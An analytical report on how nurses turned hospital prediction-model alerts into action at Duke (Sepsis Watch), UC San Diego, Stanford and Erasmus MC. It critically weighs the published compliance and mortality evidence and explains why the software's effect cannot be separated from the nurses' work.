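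Physicians told Sandhu that they preferred a nurse's call to a pop-up. They said that pop-ups slowed them down and that they tended to ignore them, but that a call got their attention immediately and caused less alarm fatigue. One compared the RRT nurse to an air traffic controller who gathers information and "calls it out to the right people". These preferences are the main argument for nurse-relayed alerts, which a nurse reviews before a physician hears of them.

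But a call that is hard to ignore also disrupts work more. "Every single call we get is completely disruptive to workflow," another physician said, and it was worse when the nurse had nothing new to report. The nurses called only the attending physician, who then had to pass the message on. One physician said that tracking down both the resident and the ED nurse would be burdensome and slow the department's work.

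The nurses often called to tell physicians something they already suspected. One physician claimed that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch 60 minutes later. This is plausible, because a blood culture could raise the model's next hourly score or be the last thing needed to turn a card black. But the physician also said that ordering the cultures meant "I was thinking about infection", though not with enough worry to start the full sepsis bundle. A call at that point might annoy the physician but still lead to treatment.

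Physicians said the calls were hard to time. A call was useful only after they had examined the patient and before they had diagnosed sepsis or completed the bundle. This helps explain why the nurses' caution caused friction. Nurses avoided calling too early by waiting for more data, but physicians were receiving the same data and might have made the diagnosis before the nurse called.

Physicians also doubted the model's accuracy. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a Sepsis Watch call about them, and said many of the false alarms were for flare-ups of chronic lung disease. But the nurses thought the model was very good. One said that many patients flagged in the ED had later arrived in the nurse's own cardiac intensive care unit.

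Both groups were probably honest about what they saw, but neither group's impression is a good measure of the model's accuracy, because they saw different patients. The nurses in intensive care saw the flagged patients who became very ill. The physicians dealt with the false alarms and remembered the sick patients nobody had called about. The project team also gave the nurses data on the programme's success, while several physicians were still asking for feedback on cases that they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught.

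Physicians and hospital leaders also disagreed about whether the ED needed help at all. Physicians told Sandhu that they thought about sepsis constantly, and that Sepsis Watch would be more useful to residents, to community hospitals with fewer resources or to hospitals with a poor record of treating sepsis. Duke's own SEP-1 results put it in that last group. Hao reports that hospital leaders treated sepsis as a high priority, while some physicians doubted that deaths from sepsis were a problem at Duke and considered the system a nuisance. The two views are partly compatible, because a physician can be good at recognising sepsis and still lose track of a repeat lactate test six hours later, which is the kind of lapse the designers had identified as the main problem.

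Some physicians were also afraid of being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. One nurse recalled that in the early days physicians would ask who was calling and whether it was about a lawsuit. The fear makes sense, because the nurse who called would remember giving the warning. This evidence comes from the nurses, who also said that relations improved as the physicians got used to the calls.

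The calls affected physicians even when no one was calling. One described waiting for a call and imagining "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down on the ED. The physician thought this was good in some ways because it encouraged vigilance. Others said they watched a patient more closely or ordered tests sooner even when they did not trust the flag.

After Sandhu's interviews, Duke acted on one of the physicians' main complaints and stopped requiring nurses to call about patients whose ED physician had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. These were the calls most likely to give physicians information they already had. Sandhu does not report how many calls the change eliminated.

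The change also made the chart review essential, because a nurse elsewhere in the hospital had to read the record to find out what the physician had decided. Nurses now had to decide whether to call at all, which the original protocol had not left to them. That decision will sometimes be hard. If a physician's notes mention pneumonia and the patient is already on antibiotics, the nurse has to work out whether the physician is treating sepsis, or only pneumonia in a patient whose sepsis nobody has recognised.

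## What Duke's results show about the nurses' contribution

Duke registered a clinical trial of Sepsis Watch (number NCT03655626) in August 2018, about two months before the launch. The trial ran from 5 November 2018 to 5 July 2019 and enrolled 32,003 adults who came to the main areas of the ED, according to Trials.co's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the public record. Duke planned to compare these patients, as a single group, with earlier patients. The primary measure was the share of patients with sepsis who completed Medicare's treatment bundle. Secondary measures included deaths in hospital, admissions to intensive care and the time to each treatment. Duke also planned to count antibiotic orders each month, which could show whether staff were treating more people who did not have sepsis.

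Searches of PubMed and the web found no peer-reviewed paper reporting the trial's results. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) says that analyses were under way and gives only figures from before the launch.

Even full results would not have shown what the nurses contributed, because Duke registered the nurses, the model and the dashboard together as parts of the intervention. *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the record, also describes a planned second phase in which RRT nurses would order treatment themselves under a protocol and staff would receive reports on their bundle compliance. Duke may later have dropped the plan for nurses to place orders.

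### Figures that measure different things

Will Ratliff, who managed innovation projects at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), presented preliminary compliance figures at a conference in 2019, as reported in Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*. DIHI's *2018 Impact Report* claims, based on the hospital's quarterly reports to Medicare, that three-hour SEP-1 compliance doubled after the launch. Later figures, including the only ones on deaths, come from *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, a 2023 marketing brochure from HIMSS, a health technology association. The table compares these claims with the published baseline.

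| Source | Patients and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real-World Integration* | 1,377 adults who developed sepsis in Duke University Hospital's ED, March to August 2018: antibiotics, lactate test and blood culture within three hours | 50.9% | Not published |
| Health Data Management | Patients with sepsis: Medicare bundle | 28% (2016 to September 2018) | 63% (October 2018 to March 2019) |
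| HIMSS | Duke University Hospital: SEP-1 | 31% | 68% |
| HIMSS | Duke Regional Hospital: SEP-1 | 49% | 73% |
| *Real-World Integration* | The same 1,377 adults: deaths in hospital | 8.9% | Not published |
| HIMSS | Three Duke hospitals: deaths from sepsis | 8% | 5.5% |

The 50.9% and the 68% measure different things in different patients, so comparing them as "before" and "after" doesn't show that compliance rose by 17 points. The 50.9% covers three items, while SEP-1 scores the whole bundle. Duke's software identified the 1,377 patients from their vital signs, laboratory results and blood cultures, whereas SEP-1 starts from the diagnosis codes in a hospital's records.

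Suppose that before the launch, 51 of 100 patients receive the three items on time, but 20 of those 51 miss a later step. The three-item score is 51% and the full-bundle score is 31%. If the full-bundle score reaches 68% after the launch, it has risen by 37 points. Subtracting 51 from 68 gives a rise of only 17 points, because it compares an easier test before the launch with a harder one afterwards. Comparing a full-bundle score before the launch with a three-item score afterwards would exaggerate the improvement.

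The committee's weekly reports used yet another measure, three-item compliance among only the patients whom a physician had already agreed to treat for sepsis. Those patients should score better than sepsis patients overall, even if care has not changed.

A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, mistakenly cites Duke's pre-launch rates for antibiotics and blood cultures as evidence that Sepsis Watch improved compliance. HIMSS puts Duke's system-wide SEP-1 compliance before the change at 51%, but its figures for individual hospitals are 30%, 31% and 49%, which cannot average 51%. The 51% may be the three-item figure, or the numbers may come from different periods.

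The fall in deaths is even harder to interpret. HIMSS gives no dates, patient numbers or adjustment for how ill the patients were, and it credits its own hospital rating scheme with guiding the project. Better detection can also lower a death rate without saving anyone. If 80 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die, the rate is 8%. If clinicians also recognise sepsis in 200 milder patients, all of whom would have survived anyway, the rate falls to 6.7% with the same 80 deaths. Duke planned to track the number of sepsis diagnoses each month, which would have helped check for this.

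Better compliance also does not establish that fewer patients died. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed 17 studies and found no moderate- or high-level evidence linking SEP-1 compliance or its introduction to sepsis mortality. All 17 were observational, so they don't rule out a benefit either. *Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure Criteria Do Not Improve Outcomes* (Sharma) discusses one health system where adherence to the recommended care improved but mortality did not.

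### What else changed in November 2018

Ratliff's figures at least compare similar measures, and a rise from 28% to 63% is large. Nearly a fifth of his "after" period came before the launch, which would tend to understate any effect of Sepsis Watch. The "before" figure is a bigger problem because it is an average over almost three years, during which compliance may already have been rising. If compliance had started at 18% and risen by two points every quarter, it would have averaged 28% over those 11 quarters. On the same trend it would have averaged 41% over the next two, so 13 of the 35 points would have come without Sepsis Watch. Duke also had another reason to improve, because Medicare was moving towards publishing hospitals' SEP-1 results. Hospitals also tend to start projects when their results are unusually bad, and some of those results would recover by chance.

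Even if Sepsis Watch caused most of the rise, comparing the months before and after its launch measures only the combined effect of several changes. Duke introduced the model, the five-minute check against fixed criteria, the nurses' calls and the treatment tracker on the same day. It had already trained the nurses, spent weeks building relations between departments and told physicians to expect calls. After the launch, frontline staff received weekly reports on their compliance.

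The model may have contributed little to the rise in compliance. In tests before the launch, two-thirds of the flagged patients already met the fixed criteria, which involve no machine learning. Someone with a list of those patients and a checklist of treatments could have improved compliance a good deal.

The nurses were plausibly that someone. Of the 1,377 patients in the baseline group, 676 missed at least one of the three items, and 521 of those did not get antibiotics on time. Early in the pilot, RRT nurses phoned a charge nurse about unfinished treatments and relied on that nurse to pass the message on. Duke changed this so that they called the patient's own ED nurse, for example when a physician had ordered antibiotics but nobody had given them. RRT nurses could spot such cases in the second version of the application, which marked both the items staff had ordered and those that were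 complete.

This would address the main failure in the baseline data, but that is inferred from how the system worked. Duke has not published how many late treatments the calls prevented, and an automatic reminder to the ED nurse might have been as effective. Duke also changed the calls and the application during the pilot, so an average over the whole period would mix several versions of the nurses' role.

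Outcome studies from other hospitals have a similar limitation. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares patients in San Diego before and after the introduction of an alert for nurses. *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, covers 11 hospitals where software alerted rapid response teams, so the result also reflects the combined effect of the software and the teams.

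### Testing the same model without the nurses

To measure the nurses' contribution, a hospital would have to keep the model, its threshold and the treatment bundle the same and change only who received the alerts. In randomly chosen weeks, an RRT nurse would review the cards and phone the physician. In the other weeks, the alerts would go straight to the physician's screen. Researchers would compare the time to antibiotics, bundle compliance and deaths. They would also need to count antibiotics given to patients without sepsis and the hours nurses spent on the alerts, since those hours would be taken from their other work.

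A third arrangement would show what the model adds. Nurses would follow up only the patients who met the fixed criteria, without using the model's predictions. If they achieved the same results, the hospital could do without the model.

Duke's team considered several ways of randomising patients and rejected them. They noted that experts can struggle with a task when they have computer support only some of the time. They also worried that the small group of trained nurses would carry what they had learned from one group of patients to the other. Alternating weeks with and without the calls would have a similar problem, since physicians used to the calls might stay more alert to sepsis in the weeks without them. Randomising whole hospitals would reduce this spillover, but three Duke hospitals are too few for such a trial. The team suggested using the pilot's data to recruit more sites.

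A trial would need far fewer patients to detect a change in compliance than a change in deaths. It would take about 760 patients with sepsis to detect a rise in three-item compliance from 51% to 61%, and about 5,700 to detect a fall in deaths from 8.9% to 6.9%, assuming 80% power, a 5% significance level and individual assignment of patients. At the baseline rate, Duke's ED would see 760 such patients in under four months and 5,700 in about two years. A trial that assigned whole weeks or hospitals instead of individual patients would take longer.

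Controlled comparisons of sepsis software are feasible in a busy ED. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, tracked nearly 600 patients over five months in 2019. Those whose clinicians had an early warning system received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who received usual care. However, that study compared a warning with no warning, while measuring the nurses' contribution at Duke would require a warning in both groups. Sendak told Scientific American that he would like standardised trials supported by outside partners with no stake in the results.

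### The validation at Summa Health

The main published test of Sepsis Watch outside Duke evaluated only the model. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied the model to records from four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The records covered 205,005 visits by 101,584 patients in 2020 and 2021.

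The model separated patients with and without sepsis well. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was between 0.906 and 0.960 across the four sites. This means the model would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 91% to 96% of the time.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was only 0.177 to 0.252. This is roughly the average PPV as the threshold drops from one that flags almost nobody to one that catches every case. The two results are compatible because sepsis is rare among ED patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found a similar combination in a widely used product from Epic, the EHR company. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, but it had a low PPV and produced many alerts. The study recommends that hospitals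 build ways of managing false positives into their clinical workflows.

Summa's earlier sepsis tool, which ran without nurses to review its flags, produced as many as 80,000 a month, and clinicians often ignored them, according to Aguilar (2025), in *Microsoft AI hype & sepsis algorithms are hard*. The validation could not show whether clinicians would respond better to Sepsis Watch, because it used old records and did not involve nurses judging red cards or physicians taking calls.

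A live system would also need new data connections and a decision about who receives the alerts. Weissman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, said in STAT's *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) that the data sources are "totally different when they're moved to real time". He called the effects of early alerts on clinical decisions, antibiotic timing and patient outcomes "the essential missing questions".

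The validation was not fully independent either. Sendak, Ratliff and other members of the Duke team co-wrote the paper, as did Srikanth Muthya and Ajit Thomas. A Sepsis Watch entry on the MIT Solve website describes Muthya and Thomas as co-founders working to show that the system can save lives.

### Duke's other hospitals and the system today

Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the EDs of its two community hospitals, Duke Regional and Duke Raleigh, in June 2019. DIHI says it used "tailored workflows" there and kept developing a separate version for each hospital. If the staffing differed while the model stayed the same, Duke could have roughly compared ways to handle the alerts across its three hospitals, but it has not published such a comparison. Duke Health's *Duke's Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED* describes only one arrangement, in which rapid response staff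 confer with the ED physician. It also mentions plans to extend the system to wards and intensive care units, although the original team had not trained the model for intensive care.

In *Meet the co-founder of Vega Health* (Cowan and Co Ting Keh, 2026), Sendak said that Sepsis Watch was still running at Duke-affiliated hospitals in June 2026. He now runs Vega Health, which offers hospitals about a dozen models developed at DIHI, including Sepsis Watch (Axios, *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI*, 2025). The interviewers are investors in the company, and one of them co-founded it.

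Sendak said in the interview that the first attempt to use Sepsis Watch outside Duke "faltered" because of "everything around" the technology. He did not name the hospital. His explanation fits the work Duke's nurses had to do to make the alerts usable, but Vega sells help with implementation, so he has a commercial reason to favour it.

It is unclear whether Summa went on to use Sepsis Watch with patients. Summa Health's *Healthcare Unlocked* describes a machine learning tool and specialised nursing teams that watch for sepsis, but does not name the tool.

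Public information about staffing at Duke dates from 2023, when a HIMSS brochure named rapid response nurses as the people who receive the cards, so that "a focused few" carry the mental load. Neither the Axios article nor the 2026 interview covers who reads the cards now, how many hours the work takes or whether nurses still phone the physicians.

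## Hospitals that wrote the nurse's part into the design

Duke's protocol required a phone call, and the nurses worked out much of what made the call useful. Three other hospitals defined the nurse's part more closely before turning on their software. At UC San Diego, the emergency nurse decides whether a physician needs to hear about a sepsis alert. At Stanford, a nurse and a physician receive the same alert and have to discuss it. At Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, nurses themselves act on a prediction about pressure ulcers. All three hospitals counted some of what nurses did with the alerts. Duke's published studies don't include such counts.

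### San Diego: the nurse decides whether to escalate

UC San Diego's model, COMPOSER, is a neural network that estimates every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medications. If a patient's data differ too much from the training cases, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and sends no alert. Its developers reported that this cut false alarms by 75%. Even so, the PPV at the chosen threshold was 20.1% in earlier tests, nearly identical to Duke's.

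COMPOSER went live on 7 December 2022 in two emergency departments, one at a specialist academic hospital and one at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, the alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a high-risk patient, and it lists the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately". A nurse who chooses the last answer can message the physician from the same window. The software sends no alert for patients who have already had the sepsis bundle, which avoids some of the redundant messages that annoyed Duke's physicians.

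The San Diego team chose nurses to receive the alerts because nurses open patients' charts often. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and could easily miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. The team also wanted nurses to judge whether an alert was worth a physician's attention, and suspected that this spared physicians unnecessary alerts.

UC San Diego Health (2024) told the public that the nursing team reviews the case with the physician and they agree on a treatment plan, but nurses often did not do this. They received an average of 235 alerts a month and chose "will notify MD immediately" for about 55% of them. They left only 5.9% unanswered, whereas Duke's nurses had cancelled a far larger share of early warning alerts.

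One likely reason is that each San Diego nurse saw an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. At Duke, figures from before the launch implied that a single nurse would handle about ten patients per 12-hour shift. San Diego's nurses had little chance to develop alert fatigue, but they also got little of the practice at judging alerts that Duke's nurses did.

This kind of filtering can raise the PPV only to a limited extent. If 200 of 1,000 alerts are correct (20%) and nurses pass on 550, including all 200 correct ones, the PPV of the messages that reach physicians is 36%. The true figure was probably lower, because nurses would have marked some correct alerts as already under treatment and misjudged others.

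Nurses misjudged some patients. The study's comparison of how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics included a group whose nurses had answered "no infection suspected". Some patients given that answer therefore had sepsis or later developed it, but the study does not report how many. The answer also silenced the alert for eight hours, twice as long as the model's four-hour forecast. "Will notify MD immediately" silenced it for 12 hours, whether or not the nurse then reached the physician. The software did not record whether they spoke, so a nurse who was called away to another patient first would have had to remember to pass on the message without a reminder.

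### Treatment and deaths in San Diego

The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 of them from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Compliance with the hospital's sepsis bundle rose from 48.3% to 53.4% overall, and it increased in both departments. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted 48.4% without COMPOSER, so the estimated gain of 5.0 points depends little on the model's adjustments. Among the items in the bundle, the share of patients who received enough intravenous fluid rose most, from 54.2% to 59.3%. The share who received timely antibiotics rose only from 82.8% to 84.6%.

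The headline result, a fall of 1.9 percentage points in deaths, depends much more on the statistical model. The observed in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The 1.9 points are the gap between 9.5% and the 11.4% that the model predicted for those months without COMPOSER. Among 1,152 patients, 1.9 points is about 22 deaths and 0.8 points is about 9.

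The model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen may be correct, because the period after the launch ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the earlier data included less than two full winters, both during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it is hard to know what a normal winter would have looked like, although the model adjusted for Covid-19 infection. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in deaths runs from 0.3 to 3.5 points, and the drop was statistically significant only at the safety-net hospital.

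The San Diego team suggested that the nurses' messages accounted for part of the benefit, because patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify the physician. For an example patient, an 80-year-old man, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose "will notify MD immediately" and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "no infection suspected".

The figures for the remaining answer weaken this explanation. When nurses reported that treatment or tests were already under way, patients received antibiotics almost as fast as the group whose nurses said they would notify the physician, with a difference of no more than an hour. The most likely reason is that nurses could tell which patients looked septic, and physicians would have treated those patients sooner anyway, though the messages may still have helped. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, existing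 illnesses and a score for organ failure, but it could not adjust for how ill a patient looked to staff.

Follow-up work in 2025 mainly concerned how to classify patients. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* lowered COMPOSER's threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 to catch more cases. When a score fell between 0.5 and 0.75, a large language model also drew on the clinical notes, the same kind that Duke's nurses had read to judge whether a flag made sense. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used COMPOSER's score to divide patients into those with probable and possible sepsis.

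### Stanford: a required conversation

Stanford's programme covered general medical wards and any kind of serious deterioration, not only sepsis. Before the launch, nurses and other non-physician staff told the project team that they often felt unable to act when they disagreed with a physician about a patient's risk, according to Li, Smith and colleagues (2022) in *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows*. The team therefore wanted the software to be a "dispassionate mediator". A nurse and a physician would receive the same alert and have to talk about the patient, even if one or both thought the alert was wrong.

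The team used Epic's Deterioration Index, which combines 31 measurements into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on 6,232 hospital stays, 152 of which involved an emergency call to the rapid response team or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. With the threshold at 65, 20% of the model's flags were correct (its positive predictive value, or PPV), and it caught 20% of these events 6 to 18 hours ahead. If both figures count patients, the model would have flagged about 150 people, of whom about 30 deteriorated, and missed about 120 others who did.

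Most clinicians in a focus group still wanted the alert under those conditions. They could accept such a weak model because the alert was only meant to start a discussion, and staff would keep looking for deteriorating patients in their usual ways.

According to a workflow handout from Stanford, a flag appears in the EHR when a patient crosses the threshold. The first time this happens in any 24-hour period, an alert also goes to the phones of the patient's nurse and junior physicians. The nurse and a senior colleague on the ward assess the patient and check whether the alert makes sense. The nurse then holds a "huddle" with the physicians, in person or by phone. Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023), the hospital's submission for an industry award, gives a two-hour limit for this.

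In the huddle, the nurse raises any concerns and the physicians suggest why the patient might be getting worse. Together they review a list of possible responses, including new orders, a family meeting, advice from intensive care and a move to a higher level of care. The nurse records who took part and what they decided, and the physicians record the likely cause. If the patient's risk stays high, the EHR alert returns every 24 hours. The procedure requires a discussion but no particular treatment.

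Stanford thus wrote down several things that Duke's nurses had to work out for themselves, such as whether to check the patient's condition first and what the conversation should cover. It was less clear about who should start the conversation. In its alerts, Stanford instructed the nurse to contact the physicians and the physicians to contact the nurse, so each could wait for the other.

In practice, the nurse often contacted the physician. Li and colleagues surveyed 19 residents, and half of those who answered said they took no action after an alert. The other half said they called or messaged the nurse or went to the bedside, and 64% said the nurse had contacted them. Nurses consistently filled in their part of the record, while physicians rarely filled in theirs. The design split the work between the two professions, but the nurses seem to have done more than their share of the coordination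 and paperwork.

Some physicians thought the alerts were redundant. In the survey, 30% said they had recently assessed the patient when the alert arrived. But the project team noticed that physicians who already knew a patient was at risk often had not taken the next steps. Duke's designers had found much the same with sepsis.

Nurses also did things the procedure did not mention. Of the 52 nurses on the first pilot ward, 30 answered a survey, and about 90% of them said the tool had changed how they cared for patients. Bedside nurses checked flagged patients more often or more thoroughly. Charge nurses, who run the ward during a shift, changed which nurse had which patients, or how many, in case a flagged patient got worse. This is articulation work. If one nurse takes fewer patients, colleagues usually have to take more, and Stanford's published accounts do not measure that extra work.

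The hospital measured how often staff completed the huddle. Its first target was 50% of flagged patients, because four out of five flags were false and staff could reasonably skip some huddles. By June 2022 the rate was about 70%, and the hospital was aiming for 80%. These rates count only recorded huddles. Completion rose after Stanford made the form easier to use in July 2021, so part of the increase may have come from staff recording more of the huddles they held.

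Little has been published about how staff experienced the huddles. Li and colleagues report that many nurses and other non-physicians felt more able to speak up for their patients, but the quotation they use to illustrate this comes from an occupational therapist in a separate project on planning end-of-life care. Holdsworth and colleagues planned about 20 interviews with clinicians, but Stanford does not appear to have published a separate study of them.

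### Patients just above and below Stanford's threshold

Stanford evaluated the programme with a regression discontinuity design, a stronger method than a before-and-after comparison. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) compared patients whose highest scores fell just below and just above the alert threshold of 65. A patient whose highest score is 64 is probably about as ill as one whose highest score is 66, but only the second triggers an alert. If the risk of a bad outcome drops suddenly at 65, the alert and the response to it are the likely cause.

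Of 9,938 patients on four wards, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold. For patients at the threshold, the programme reduced the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be very small or very large. When the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold, the result was no longer statistically significant.

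Patients who were not part of the programme showed no such drop at a score of 65, which is evidence that the programme caused it. However, the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. Staff may not need an alert to see that a patient with a much higher score is in danger.

The study found no significant change in deaths, with an estimated fall of 0.4 points and a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6. The main outcome also largely counted actions that staff decide to take, such as rapid response calls. A huddle might prevent a call by getting the patient treated sooner. But the huddle's list also included asking for a critical care nurse, who might come to the bedside without a formal call. That would lower the count even if the patient was just as ill.

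### Rotterdam: nurses act on the prediction themselves

Pressure ulcers are wounds that form where skin is under pressure for too long, often in patients who cannot easily turn over in bed. Nurses do most of the work to prevent them, so a nurse who accepts a prediction of risk can usually act on it without persuading a physician. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* (Spoon, de Vroed and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on three wards at Erasmus MC between June and September 2023.

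The software, DRAAI (a play on the Dutch word for "turn"), calculated each patient's risk once a day from the EHR. Until that May, nurses had to fill in a risk questionnaire twice a week, and they found DRAAI much less of a burden. They looked at its list of at-risk patients on a web page, usually together at the morning meeting. For each patient on the list, they were supposed to use their own judgment and, if necessary, a standard risk scale, and then write a care plan with preventive measures. The page showed whether the patient had a plan.

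DRAAI flagged 128 of 428 admissions at least once. Of those 128, 101 had a care plan and 27 never did. Nurses had written 29 of the plans before the first alert. The other 72 came after an alert, 54 of them within 48 hours. The paper's abstract includes all 101 plans when it describes nearly 80% of predictions as "followed by" a plan.

Nurses also wrote plans for 43 of the 300 admissions that DRAAI never flagged. In total they wrote 144 plans, 72 after an alert and 72 without one. Half of the recorded prevention plans therefore began with the nurses' own judgment, even with the software running. Nurses might also have written some of the other 72 without an alert, perhaps later.

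During the pilot, the project team found that some care plans contained no preventive measures. The web page had been showing a green tick for any plan, so the team changed it to show the tick only for plans that included such measures. The study did not test whether fewer patients developed ulcers.

Fifty-five of the 140 nurses on the wards completed a questionnaire. Depending on the question, between 15 and 26 of them said they had not used DRAAI, though some of these may have seen it at the morning meetings. Of the 40 who had used it and answered the question, 35 agreed that it helped them assess risk. Trust was weaker, with 38% of respondents giving a neutral answer about it. Sixteen nurses thought the software rated risk higher than they would have, and 16 thought it rated risk lower, including five who agreed with both statements.

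### Where the written procedures stopped

The nurses in Rotterdam had no way to record in the software that they disagreed. One complained that the exclamation mark stayed beside a patient's name even when the nurse thought the prediction was wrong. Some nurses thought DRAAI was supposed to detect existing ulcers, so flagging a patient with healthy skin looked like an error. On ward visits, the project team explained the difference between predicting ulcers and detecting them, and most nurses then agreed that these patients had several risk factors. In San Diego, a nurse could reject an alert with one click, which was less irritating but meant that nobody had to discuss the decision.

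The hospitals also differed in how much explaining they left to staff. San Diego's alert listed the main reasons for a score, and Stanford's software showed how much each measurement contributed to it. Nurses at both hospitals could therefore explain a score to a physician better than Duke's nurses, who had only the colour of a card to go on. DRAAI initially gave no reasons. The project team added a page listing the factors the model used, but nurses kept asking which ones applied to a particular patient.

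The nurses in Rotterdam also helped fix the software. On the first day they pointed out that the page did not show the status of care plans properly, and the developers fixed it before the next morning. They noticed that the software kept predicting ulcers in patients who already had them. They also suggested more risk factors, and the developers added some, including oxygen therapy. The developers updated the page or the model five times during the pilot and lowered the threshold slightly, so the 128 flagged admissions do not all come from the same version.

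This depended on having the project team nearby. Its members attended 35 morning meetings, made 15 informal visits and held 10 teaching sessions, and they spent about 24 hours on ward activities, not counting preparation. A hospital that bought finished software would need someone else to answer the nurses' questions and act on their suggestions.

Less is known about what staff improvised in San Diego and at Stanford, because records of which button a nurse pressed don't capture it and neither hospital has published interviews as detailed as Sandhu's at Duke. The hospitals' published procedures do not cover what a nurse should do when a physician fails to reply, or when the nurse is too busy to respond to the alert. Nurses in San Diego presumably had to decide when and how to approach the physician, as Duke's nurses did. This may have been easier for them because they worked in the same department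 as the physician and were caring for the patient themselves.

### Why the nurses' effect remains unknown

Like Duke's trial, these studies can't separate the effect of the software from that of the nurses' new task, because each hospital introduced the two together. In San Diego, both emergency departments sent the alerts to nurses, so the study could not compare them with alerts sent to someone else. At Stanford, patients just above the threshold got the alert, the nurse's assessment and the huddle, while those just below it got none of them. Gallo and colleagues state that they tested the whole package, not its parts. The pilot in Rotterdam had no comparison group.

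Stanford's award submission goes further than this evidence allows. It claims a 20% reduction in deterioration events, without describing how the hospital calculated it, and links the reduction to a nurse taking part in every completed huddle. But physicians recorded very little, so a huddle without a nurse would probably not have appeared in the records. Even if nurses attended every huddle, there would be no huddles without them for comparison.

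In an interview for *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024), Ron Li, the senior researcher on the outcome study, described the intervention as "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened." If he is right, it matters a good deal whether the nurse has to start that conversation.

Stanford had planned a study that could have helped answer this. Holdsworth and colleagues proposed to compare three arrangements on six wards. After a ten-month baseline, the alerts would go only to physicians, who would start the response. The hospital would then add the nurses one ward at a time, until both professions received the alerts on every ward and either could start the huddle. Comparing the last two arrangements would have shown what alerting the nurses added.

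The programme that Gallo and colleagues evaluated ran on four wards and alerted nurses and physicians together. The researchers do not mention a physician-only stage, and Stanford does not appear to have published the planned comparison.

The comparison might have been inconclusive anyway. Holdsworth and colleagues calculated that the study could detect a fall of roughly 18% to 30% in rapid response calls between the baseline and the final arrangement, depending on how the wards differed. The physician-only stage was much shorter than the baseline. A rough calculation from their simplest assumptions suggests that adding the nurses would have had to cut calls by about 30% for the study to have a good chance of detecting the change.

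Nurses would still have been part of the response in the physician-only stage. Physicians would have had to hold the huddle with the rest of the clinical team, and nurses would have kept watching the patients. So the study would have measured the benefit of alerting nurses and letting them start the discussion, but not the value of everything else they did once a patient was flagged.

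## Deployments that did not provide for the extra work

The hospitals in San Diego, Stanford and Rotterdam decided which staff would handle their software's output before turning it on. Other health services have introduced tools without providing all the staff, equipment or authority that the extra work required. Researchers have closely studied two such cases: a kidney injury alert that the National Health Service (NHS) made compulsory in England's acute hospitals in 2015, and Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which nurses in Thailand used in clinics rather than hospitals.

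### The kidney alert in two English hospitals

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is sudden and potentially lethal kidney damage. In *Dismembering organisation*, Bailey, Pierides and colleagues (2020) cite estimates that it affects up to 15% of hospital admissions in England and that hospitals could prevent 30% of associated deaths. It can occur on almost any ward, and staff who don't specialise in kidneys often know little about it.

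The NHS algorithm is a fixed rule and involves no machine learning. It uses creatinine, a by-product of muscle metabolism that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail to clear it. The algorithm compares a new creatinine result with the patient's baseline from earlier results and assigns a stage from one to three if the rise passes set thresholds. In the international classification of 2012, creatinine at 1.5 times the baseline is stage one, twice the baseline is stage two and three times is stage three. A result of 120 would therefore count as stage one in a patient whose usual value is 80, but not in a patient with long-standing kidney disease whose usual value is 110.

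National guidance described three phases: laboratory software would detect the change, the hospital would tell clinicians about it, and staff would start the right care. The algorithm covered only detection, so each hospital had to design the other two phases.

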